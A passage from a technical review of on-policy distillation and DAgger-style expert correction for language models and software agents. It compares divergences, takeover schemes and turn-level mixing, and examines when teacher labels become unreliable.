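They also varied λ, the share of student-written text used in training. On summaries and translation, students did better with λ at 0.5 or 1 than at 0, and on translation λ = 1 was best. On maths, accuracy generally rose with λ once it exceeded 0.25. ImitKD, which they ran as forward KL with λ = 0.5, did worse than fully on-policy training. Across the two smaller students, the gain in BLEU from fully on-policy training was 53% larger than the gain from ImitKD.

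These results support training on the learner's own states, but drift may not be the only reason for them. The summaries had at most 64 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. Student-written text is also more varied, because the student writes a new response each time it sees a prompt, while a fixed dataset repeats the same one. In one experiment, on-policy training with 5% of the XSum articles (10,000) and no human summaries beat both ImitKD and ordinary distillation with the whole dataset. At the usual setting of 40,000 steps with 32 texts each, every article would come up about 128 times, each time with a new summary for the teacher to label.

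The best divergence depended on the task. On summaries, the choice of divergence made little difference when the student always picked its most likely token, but when it sampled more freely, reverse KL and similar divergences gave better but less varied results. Reverse KL was much better than forward KL for training a student to follow many kinds of instructions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reverse KL makes the student focus on the main purpose of an instruction.

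A student can outperform its teacher. In a test where both models had the same size and design, the teacher solved 20.5% of the maths problems. The student started at 14.4% and did better than the teacher after distillation. However, generating text during training on the maths task took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation as training on a fixed dataset.

### Reasoning models

Two years later, developers were using the same idea on models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training smaller models in two phases. Each student first trained on responses that larger Qwen3 models had written. It then wrote its own responses and trained to match a larger model's probabilities on them.

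The report compares this second phase with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
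| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. A likely reason is that the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning on maths typically scores only whether the final answer is right.

The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the training of the strong teacher that distillation needs. The 1,800 hours cover only the student's last phase, and Qwen's teachers had already been through reinforcement learning. The student also scored below its teachers, the smaller of which, Qwen3-32B, scored 81.4 on the same problems.

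Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in October 2025 with its sampled-token version. Supervised training on 400,000 teacher-written responses brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts with four responses each, then raised it to 70%. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which had already been through Qwen's full training. It has the same size and architecture as the student, so the student had the capacity to represent it.

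Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure applies if the text already exists, and the higher one includes generating it. The company extrapolated both figures from the trend in smaller runs rather than training on the 2 million responses it thinks would be needed, and it acknowledges that the trend could stall.

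### Use in 2026

Several model reports from 2026 include on-policy distillation. Zhao and colleagues list GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, MiMo-V2-Flash from Xiaomi, Nemotron-Cascade 2 from Nvidia, the coding model KAT-Coder-V2, and a Tencent model for robots.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one of the largest uses of on-policy distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained separate specialist models for different domains, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then combined their abilities in one model through on-policy distillation from the specialists, with a reverse KL loss. This entirely replaced the stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that the company had previously used to combine abilities. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the purpose of distillation is no longer only to make a small copy of a big model.

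DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the response. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the company found that scores based only on sampled tokens can make the gradient noisy and training unstable. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the full comparison needs about 1.28 billion teacher probabilities for a 10,000-token response. DeepSeek therefore stores the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and computes the probabilities from it when training needs them.

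In verl, an open library for training language models, users can choose forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens or reverse KL estimated from the sampled token. They can also choose whether to differentiate the loss directly or treat it as a reward.

### Choosing the divergence for long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations of prefix source and KL direction on maths. The student was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the teachers had 4 and 8 billion, and each run lasted 1,000 steps.

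When training texts were 128 tokens long, accuracy hardly depended on whether the student or the teacher had written the prefix. With texts of up to 4,096 tokens, students that trained on their own prefixes were 3.55 percentage points more accurate on average. We would expect this pattern if drift grows with length. It is better evidence for drift than the T5 results because the comparison holds the divergence and the number of steps fixed, though not the amount of computation. For short texts, a student could reach the same accuracy with much less computation by reusing stored teacher responses and probabilities.

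Reverse KL gave an average of 2.45 points higher accuracy than forward KL, but in the long runs it made the student almost certain of every token, and the student's answers grew towards the 8,192-token limit. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher and student-written prefixes, the reverse-KL student solved 47.4% of one set of problems with an average of 8,189 tokens, while the forward-KL student solved 46.4% with an average of 2,031.

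This certainty also hindered later reinforcement learning, which improves a model by reinforcing its better attempts and so needs the attempts to differ. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% on their training curves, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. A loss that was mostly forward KL with some reverse KL kept nearly all of the accuracy and avoided the very long answers. Pure reverse KL worked better when training started with short texts and lengthened them only while the student's predictions stayed varied enough. With the smaller teacher, this raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 40.0% and shortened the average answer from 8,185 tokens to 2,688.

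*OPD Before RL* (2026) also favours forward KL as preparation for reinforcement learning. On science questions that a model graded against a list of criteria, forward KL gave higher scores than reverse KL at most points in training and more varied predictions throughout. But the forward-KL version used the teacher's most likely tokens, while the reverse-KL version used an estimate from the sampled token. Some of the difference may come from how much of the teacher's distribution each version used.

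### Skills and facts

A student can only get labels on text it can write. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested what this limit keeps a student from learning, using artificial tasks and four student models. Some teachers could carry out a procedure that the student could not, and others knew facts that the student had never learned. Each run went through 20,000 prompts three times.

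The share of exactly correct answers rose from near zero to over 95% in all four students with the skill teachers, but never went above about 30% with the fact teachers, even on the training prompts. The remaining gap was mostly at positions where the answer depended on a missing fact. At those positions, the teacher gave the correct digits high probability, while the student spread its probability over several candidates it could not distinguish.

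This limit helps explain why practical recipes begin with supervised training on text the student didn't write. Thinking Machines notes that such training can make new tokens likely, whereas reverse KL mainly selects among continuations the student could already produce. So when the company built an assistant that had to know the company's internal documents, it first trained the model on those documents, then used on-policy distillation to train its behaviour as an assistant.

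## How are models corrected when they act over many turns?

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and then reads the result. Correcting an agent turn by turn is the closest match to classic DAgger among the ways of training language models.

When an agent makes an early mistake, it can change its environment as well as the text. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and edits the wrong file. The edit stays on the disk, so the next test run gives a new error message, and the agent starts working on a problem it created. Demonstrations by an expert who goes straight to the right file don't include this situation, just as the expert Mario player's demonstrations didn't include being pressed against an obstacle.

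Turns are also a practical unit for correction. A software task may take many thousands of tokens but only 80 turns, so an expert can write out a complete action for each turn. The expert can also take control between turns without having to finish a half-written command. But the prompt and the text no longer contain the whole state. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Branching On-Policy Distillation* that to restart an agent mid-run, trainers must also restore its environment, either from a saved copy or by replaying the earlier actions.

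### Drift by turn

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far student agents stray from an expert on software tasks. The students had 7 and 32 billion parameters and had already trained on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers collected 50 runs per model on ten tasks and used another model to turn the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar lists. They then compared the student and expert histories using the Fréchet distance, which grows as two sets of points differ more in average or spread.

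The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between the expert's own runs stayed very low, so the growth isn't just the random variation that builds up in any long run, though some of it may still be harmless.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found a similar trend in text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is high when the teacher gives that text low probability, rose with each turn. It fell only slightly between steps 100 and 200 of on-policy distillation. High perplexity could mean that the student is acting badly or that the teacher is predicting badly in unfamiliar situations.

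### The expert takes over

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, *on-policy expert corrections*, is a takeover at a random point:

1. The trainers pick a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the task until that turn.
3. The expert continues from there to the end. The software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, and nothing in it tells the expert that another model did the earlier work.
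4. The trainers run the task's tests and keep only the runs that pass. They discard any run that the student finished before the switch, along with runs that contain long repetitive stretches.
5. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the input as context, but the trainers leave them out of the loss, which is called *masking*.

In one run, the student had to fix a program that ignored a user's list of files to skip. It spent 29 turns rereading the same few files without finding the cause. The expert took over, read the rest of one of those files, and found two places where the code accepted a single piece of text but not a list. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug, corrected the code over several attempts, and passed the tests.

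The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests in which an agent succeeds if its changes to the code pass tests it hasn't seen. The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 expert runs before the experiment began. Further training gave these results:

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
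| 961 takeover runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| With takeover runs, but without masking | 31.8% |
| With takeover runs, but without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The best mix contains almost as many runs as the 3,000-run expert set, so more data doesn't explain its 4-point advantage. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on 961 runs of each kind solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 expert runs. With 500 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither gap is conclusive by itself. The 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from takeovers than from expert runs, although its expert was an open 32-billion-parameter model.

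Without masking, the student also learns to repeat its own turns, including the fruitless ones. This removed nearly all of the larger student's gain. Training the larger student on runs it had written entirely itself made it much worse, even though every run had passed the tests. The smaller student did equally well with and without masking, and training on its own successful runs helped it little if at all.

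The filter for repetitive runs removed any run in which the agent gave the same command three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. At 32 billion parameters, it removed only 45 runs, under 4% of the total, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 points. An agent can get stuck in a loop and still solve an easy task, so a run that passes the tests may not be worth copying. Loops remained common after training. Among runs that ended without a submission, a language model classified 54% of the best student's failures as getting stuck in a loop, compared with 50% for the student trained on 3,000 expert runs.

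Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the expert takes over. They made three training sets of equal size, in which the expert took over at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and added the same number of expert runs to each. The resulting students solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of tasks, respectively. DAgger's logic predicts this order, since later switches give the student more time to drift, but the results differ by at most eight tasks.

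### A teacher's answer at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original loop. They ran five rounds with 512 tasks each:

1. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise.
2. Whichever model acts, the teacher writes the action it would take given the history so far. If the student is acting, the software records the teacher's action without carrying it out.
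3. The trainers discard runs that don't end with a valid submission. The submitted code doesn't have to pass the tests.
4. The student trains on the teacher's actions for three passes through the fresh batch, using ordinary supervised training. The next round starts with the updated student and, at first, a lower β.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised for code. All the methods used the same agent software. The scores cover 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 34 wouldn't run in the researchers' setup:

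| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores compare training methods on small models and don't measure what the best models can do. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, because it used 293 tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338. Cloning used 684 successful teacher runs, but a lack of data doesn't seem to have limited it. On a fixed subset of 100 tasks, the cloned 4B student peaked at 20% and then fell to 19% with more training, while the turn-level student reached 26%.

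The researchers also tracked how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the teacher's, measured by reverse KL in states the student reached by itself. Before training, the average was about 0.27. Cloning lowered it to 0.10, but it rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With turn-level mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This is good evidence that mixing reduces drift, because the models are compared in states the student actually reaches. On-policy distillation trains on those same states, yet its reverse KL was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 training samples. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute this to weak early runs, in which the teacher mostly labels failed attempts.

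A language model then sorted the failures by type. Before training, the 4B student submitted nothing on 47.9% of tasks. Cloning, distillation and mixing all reduced this to between 1.5% and 2.4%, so a large part of what they taught was how to finish a task. The methods differed more in the quality of the submissions. Among the patches that failed, 20.3% had syntax or runtime errors after cloning, 17.6% after distillation and 15.9% after turn-level mixing. Repetitive loops accounted for 44.3% of the distilled student's runs without a submission and 22.7% of the turn-level student's, but those percentages are based on only about seven and ten runs.

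The student had less control than the name DAgger suggests. Over the five rounds, β was 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the teacher took most of the turns in every round. With β at 0.6, the student kept control for an average of 1.7 turns at a time, and only about 1% of five-turn stretches consisted entirely of its own actions. The training data therefore contains many histories with a few student mistakes but almost none like the 29 turns of fruitless reading above. DAgger's guarantee also requires β to approach zero, which it did not do here.

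### What a takeover loses and gains

As with the driving takeovers, the longer the expert works, the less its labels cover states the student would reach by itself. By the expert's twentieth turn, its commands may have fixed most of the student's mistakes. The student's turns also go out of date as training changes which mistakes it makes. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no known guarantee like DAgger's, and suggest collecting new takeovers over several rounds.

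A takeover makes it possible to check the expert's work, because the environment carries out every expert action and tests can be run on the final result. With turn-level labels, the teacher's answer at a student turn is never carried out, so we don't know where it would have led. But keeping only the runs that pass the tests removes those the expert could not rescue, so the student gets no labels from the worst situations it creates. This matters less if those situations are beyond repair, since DAgger can't do much with them either.

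Takeovers also work when the teacher is a closed model. The student trains on the text of the teacher's actions, so the trainers don't need the teacher's token probabilities, which most forms of on-policy distillation require. This allowed Lauffer and colleagues to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. Turn-level mixing has the same advantage because it also trains on the teacher's text.

In Li, Qiang and colleagues' experiments, turn-level mixing beat takeovers by 2.8 points with the 4B student and 2.5 points with the 8B student. Their takeover variant differs from Lauffer and colleagues' method in that the teacher also labelled the student's opening turns, and runs didn't have to pass the tests. With takeovers, 15.7% of the 4B student's failed patches changed the wrong file, compared with 19.7% with turn-level mixing. Longer stretches of expert work may teach a student more about how to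 search a large codebase.

An expert can also correct one step and then hand control back. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2025) does this with a method called SCoRe. The student first attempts the whole task. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest mistake and replaces that step, and the student continues from there. The teacher can do this up to five times, and the trainers keep the run if the student eventually succeeds. The student still writes most of the run, and its success is an indirect check on the teacher's corrections.

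Because SCoRe deletes each mistake before the student continues, the student mostly learns from the supervised data to avoid errors, not to recover from them. Lyu and colleagues prove that the extra loss over H steps is at most Hε, compared with growth in H² for cloning. But they define ε as the error rate in the student's own states and count each error as 1, so the bound follows from adding up the steps. The proof assumes the harder part, that training on corrected runs makes ε small in those states.

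### When the teacher should step back

Li, Zheng and colleagues tested the teacher's share directly. They mixed student and teacher turns during distillation, using reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's. In their preferred version, β started at 1, fell smoothly to zero over the first 80% of training, and stayed there. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the average success rates were:

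| Teacher's share of turns | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 16.1% |
| Falls from 100% to zero | 19.9% |
| Fixed at 25% | 16.1% |
| Fixed at 50% | 15.6% |
| Fixed at 75% | 14.8% |

As the fixed share grew, the student earned more partial credit but completed fewer tasks. The researchers think a student with constant help learns to reproduce good intermediate steps but doesn't learn to finish a task without a teacher. They also tested a method that hands the rest of a run to the teacher the first time the two models disagree strongly. This method did slightly worse than ordinary distillation for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, perhaps because the student never practised the end of a task.

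These results seem to conflict with Li, Qiang and colleagues' success with a teacher that never took less than 60% of the turns. The labels may explain the difference, because Li, Qiang and colleagues' teacher writes out a better action even when the student is in control, while Li, Zheng and colleagues' teacher only scores the student's action on those turns. The tasks and students differ too, so a lower final β might have helped the software agents as well.

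A schedule can't respond to what happens in a particular run. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, instead let the teacher step in more often when the two models disagree. The student first proposes an action. For each token in it, let r be the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The disagreement on that token is

g = r − 1 − ln r

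which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.01, g is about 2.71. Writing s for the average of g over the action, the teacher replaces the whole action with probability s/(1 + s). An average of 0.25 gives a 20% chance, and an average of 1 gives a 50% chance. As the student improves, the models disagree less and the teacher steps back without a fixed schedule.

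On the simulated science experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 17.1% after ordinary distillation and 27.5% with this method, slightly above its teacher's 26.1%. Part of the gain came from adjusting the loss on the teacher's turns. Sampled reverse KL requires tokens sampled from the student, so the trainers multiply each teacher token's term by the student's probability divided by the teacher's. Without this weighting, the score was 21.5%. The weighting corrects the loss after a given prefix, but it doesn't correct for the teacher having helped produce some of those prefixes.

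### Following the student's history or its words

An agent's state consists of the history of earlier turns and the tokens it has already written in the current turn. On-policy distillation normally takes both from the student. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied the source of each separately. In every case, the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the current action. The teacher also had written guidance on how to do the task, but it started as the same model as the student, so differences in size or architecture can't explain the results.

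For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on the simulated shopping task, the success rates were:

| | Teacher writes the current action | Student writes the current action |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher's history** | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| **Student's history** | 73.3% | 58.9% |

The bottom left cell is closest to DAgger, because the student reaches the state and the expert supplies the whole action. The bottom right cell is ordinary on-policy distillation. Across three models and four environments, the DAgger-like combination had the highest success rate of the four in 10 of 12 cases. On-policy distillation had the lowest in all 12, trailing the DAgger-like combination by 3.6 to 14.4 points.

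Student histories are useful because they contain mistakes to correct. Between 83% and 85% of them included an unresolved error, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's. But if the student has also begun the current action, the teacher may have to continue a bad plan. When the 8B teacher wrote the whole action after an unresolved error, a model judged 80.2% of its actions appropriate. That share fell to 70.7% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning, and to 56.2% when the student had also written half of the command.

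Gao and colleagues then restarted trained 14-billion-parameter students from histories that already contained errors. Students trained on the DAgger-like combination fixed the errors most often and completed the most tasks. Students trained on teacher histories did better than the on-policy student when they started fresh, but about the same when they started from these histories. This tests DAgger's intended benefit more directly than an overall score does, because every student starts from the same errors.

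Fully student-written examples were still useful in a mixture. With the same 14B model, splitting the training budget equally among the four combinations beat using the DAgger-like combination alone by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The best schedule tested put most of the fully teacher-written examples in the first half of training and most of the fully student-written ones in the second half. This resembles DAgger's falling β, except that the student gradually takes over the words within a turn as well as the turns themselves.

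### People as the expert

In all the experiments above, the expert is a model. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that people could provide the corrections, but they didn't test this. Some developers of agents that operate computers and phones already use people to correct them. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), annotators supervise the agent during its live runs, and the developers periodically replace it with a newer version so that the corrections address its current weaknesses. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), people interactively annotate the states in which the agent fails. A teacher model then scores the agent's work and takes over, because human annotation can't supply enough corrections.

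## Can labels be trusted in states the labeller would not reach?

DAgger assumes the expert's answer is correct in every state the learner reaches. That was safe for the Mario planner, which had full access to the game and could compute a move from any position. But DAgger collects the learner's states because experts rarely reach them, so other labellers may have little experience there. If a labeller doesn't know what to do in those states, the term u in DAgger's guarantee becomes large, because u is the additional loss a mistake causes after the expert takes over.

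### Reusing text that a person wrote

The label that takes the least work to obtain is a word someone has already written. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) trains a model on human text, keeping each word of the input with probability k and otherwise replacing it with one sampled from the model. The model must then predict the next word of the original text. During training k falls from 1 towards 0, much like the expert's share of control in DAgger. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the loss is the same as in ordinary training and only the prefix changes.

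Unlike in DAgger, nobody looks at the altered prefix before choosing the label. Suppose the original caption is "Two dogs play in the snow" and the model replaces "play" with "in". The prefix is now "Two dogs in", but the label is still the original fourth word, "in". Training therefore teaches the model to write "Two dogs in in", where a person continuing the altered text would probably write "the".

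The method still raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6 on image captions, and Bengio and colleagues won a captioning competition with it. Replacing words with random ones from the dictionary gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from noise of any kind. When the model's own words always replaced the originals, the score fell to 11.2. By contrast, DAgger's Mario player did almost as well when the expert handed over control all at once rather than gradually. That expert's labels were based on the state of the game.

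Bengio and colleagues explain the low score by the difficulty of learning from an untrained model's output. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found a deeper problem, which is that the objective is inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution of texts, training settles on a different one. For texts of two words, his derivation implies that the ideal model predicts the second word x₂ after a first word z with probability

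k · P(x₂ | z) + (1 − k) · P(x₂)

where P(x₂) is how common the word is in second place overall. Suppose half the texts read "Canberra, Australia" and half read "Ottawa, Canada", and k is 0.5. When the trainer keeps "Canberra", the label is always "Australia". When the model's sample happens to be "Canberra", the label comes from a text chosen without regard to that sample, so half the time it is "Canada". The ideal model therefore writes "Canberra, Canada" in a quarter of the texts that begin with "Canberra". With k at 0, it does so in half of them.

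In that limit, the model learns which words are common at each position and ignores the prefix, so its earlier mistakes don't affect its later words. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well because training stopped before reaching this solution. The tasks probably helped too, because an input such as an image or a sentence to parse determines much of the output. The original next word is therefore often acceptable whatever the model wrote before it.

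The same idea is safer for physical systems. In *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) used recorded data to correct a model's errors in multi-step prediction, which improved predictions of dynamical systems and video textures. If a model predicts a slightly wrong angle for a pendulum, the recorded next angle is still a sensible target because it pulls the prediction back towards the real path. In text, once a generated sentence diverges from the recorded one, the recorded next word often can't bring it back.

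Some parsing researchers avoided the problem with a *dynamic oracle*, a program that adapts the label to the mistakes the parser has already made. No such program exists for open-ended writing, so the labeller has to read the altered text, which takes a teacher model little compute.

### What a teacher's score misses

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model answered a question about ice cubes in a hot pan. Its wrong final answer was not penalised because it followed from the wrong reasoning before it. The teacher's label was correct as a prediction of text. The company calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher gives the student's behaviour high probability. But after a bad prefix, the teacher may give high probability to more bad text.

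In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, with a reasoning model built from it as the teacher. The student sometimes fell into repeating itself, and the teacher gave the repeated tokens about the same probabilities as the student did. Any good language model will predict that a loop continues, so the penalty for repetition nearly disappears where the student most needs it.

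The teacher can also be uncertain when the KL is low. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, had a small student answer 512 maths problems and measured a 30-billion-parameter teacher's uncertainty along the responses. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher was highly uncertain even as the reverse KL fell from one part of the response to the next. The two models' predictions can match because both models are uncertain about what should come next.

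*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) measured how often scores mislead, looking only at the tokens of the final answer, which software can check. The study used one correct and one incorrect response from Qwen3-1.7B for each of 500 maths problems. A score counted as noisy if it penalised a correct answer or rewarded a wrong one. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 20.4% of the correct answers and 40.8% of the wrong ones had noisy scores, or 30.6% overall. The overall share rose to 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one.

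The largest teacher penalised 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones, so the sign of its score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Ding and Zhang attribute this to the distance between the two models, which makes the student's text less like what a larger teacher would write. The sign is a harsh test, though, because it ignores the size of the penalty. If the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the score is only about −0.009, which would barely affect training. A teacher that rewards a wrong answer may also have already penalised the wrong reasoning before it.

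Scores averaged over whole responses look better. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that a randomly chosen correct response had a higher average score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% of the time with one teacher and 75% with another, where chance would give 50%. Yet distillation from the second teacher didn't improve the student. They suspect that this teacher's scores for different tokens pulled the student's parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

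### Can the teacher still solve the problem?

Having the teacher finish the student's responses tests the teacher's competence more directly. Li, Zuo and colleagues selected student responses longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at several points, and had the teacher continue. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. The student was probably stuck in many of these very long responses, so this test concentrates on hard cases.

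In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss on a broader sample. Their 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 57.8% of the problems in eight maths benchmarks from scratch. When it continued student responses that had been cut off between 20% and 80% of the way through, it solved 53.7%. The 1.7-billion-parameter student solved only 22.5% of them alone. So the student's text made the teacher somewhat worse, but the teacher could still correctly finish many attempts that the student would have failed.

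A teacher's skill at solving problems from scratch didn't guarantee that it could continue a student's partial solution well. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score by 3.8 points from scratch but by only 0.5 from student prefixes. When Ma and colleagues then distilled from this stronger teacher in the usual way, the student scored 39.4%, slightly below the 40.0% it reached with the original teacher.

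These tests measure how well the teacher can continue a text, whereas ordinary distillation uses only its next-token probabilities. A teacher that would change direction 50 tokens later may still give high probability to the student's next, unhelpful token. Distillation therefore does not transfer some of the teacher's knowledge to the student.

### What unreliable labels do to the student

Ding and Zhang trained one student only on responses with noisy final-answer scores, another only on responses without them, and a third on all the responses. Surprisingly, all three reached similar accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems after a similar number of steps.

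They then removed the teacher and gave the least likely 20% of the student's tokens the same penalty of −0.5. This worked about as well as distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Making the penalty larger where the student was more uncertain worked better, reaching 50.0% against 35.1% for distillation. A fixed reward of +0.2 for the same tokens destroyed the model within 40 steps.

If a fixed penalty does as well as a teacher, the teacher's corrections can't account for much of the gain in this setting. Training may have mostly stopped the student from sampling tokens to which it already assigned low probability. But the student was a Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched off, and its responses lengthened to about 12,000 tokens during training, so the training may have restored a way of reasoning the model already had. A fixed penalty could hardly have taught the unfamiliar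 procedures that other students learned from skilled teachers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested the case in which bad prefixes should do the most harm. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 maths problems that it solved at most three-quarters of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they tried, which included full fine-tuning and small add-on modules. The KL divergence to the teacher kept falling during training, so the student was becoming more like its teacher on text the student had written, without becoming more accurate. The same software raised a smaller student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems, which is evidence that a bug did not cause the drop.

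The evidence that wrong prefixes caused the decline is weaker. Most of the results come from one run on 30 test problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The original student's score also varied between 40.0% and 46.7%, so a single baseline score that was high by chance could make several configurations look worse than they are. Training directly on correct solutions also lowered accuracy, by 11.7 points in one run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their successful comparison used a different student and easier problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wrong prefixes.

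Longer student texts can also make training unstable. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with six different limits on response length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, late in training, the student's likely tokens suddenly stopped matching the teacher's. In the longest runs, the student first became uncertain at the ends of its responses, and the uncertainty then spread towards the beginning, as did the teacher's. We would expect this if the teacher's labels got worse in unfamiliar text and the student's text got worse in response.

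A teacher with a high test score can also give bad labels for reasons other than unfamiliar states. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a student that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from a larger model in the same family, which scored slightly higher. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using its own earlier version as the teacher had nearly the same effect. Matching token probabilities transferred the teacher's way of reasoning, which was worse for this student than the one it already had.

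Sriraman and colleagues' argument for on-policy training assumes that the teacher errs at a constant rate, though they acknowledge that the teacher's feedback can be less useful on some prefixes sampled from the student. If the error rate rises with the length of the student's text, more on-policy training produces more bad labels as well as more relevant states.

### Filtering the student's text

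One way to get better labels is to keep the student's text close to what the teacher would write. Wu and colleagues do this with *speculative knowledge distillation*. The student proposes each token, and the teacher checks whether it is among the teacher's K most likely ones. If not, the teacher samples a replacement, and the student continues from there. With K = 2, the teacher in the earlier example rejects "Sydney", its third choice, and will probably write "Canberra", so the student does not have to continue from "Sydney".

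Wu and colleagues' own method can let the teacher write for longer. After a rejection, the teacher continues until it produces a token among the student's K most likely, and then the student resumes. Training uses reverse KL on the student's tokens and forward KL on the teacher's. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on maths was 3.28 points higher than with ordinary distillation. By step 60, the student had passed the score that ordinary distillation reached at step 279.

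Filtering moves the training text away from what the student writes by itself, so the student sees fewer of its own mistakes. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied how much the teacher intervened while keeping the maximum response length fixed. Peak accuracy was 67.0% with no intervention, 68.5% at an intervention level of 15.6%, and 64.5% at 31.5%. Heavy intervention lowered the peak but made training more stable, as the student kept more of its peak accuracy through the rest of training than at the other levels. The differences are small and come from one probe, but they agree with the agent experiments in which a large fixed teacher share did worse than none.

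Simpler changes can also help. Fu and colleagues excluded the student's least likely tokens when sampling its text, which keeps the prefixes more ordinary. They also compared the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the token the student wrote. Average maths accuracy rose from 36.4% to 41.7%.

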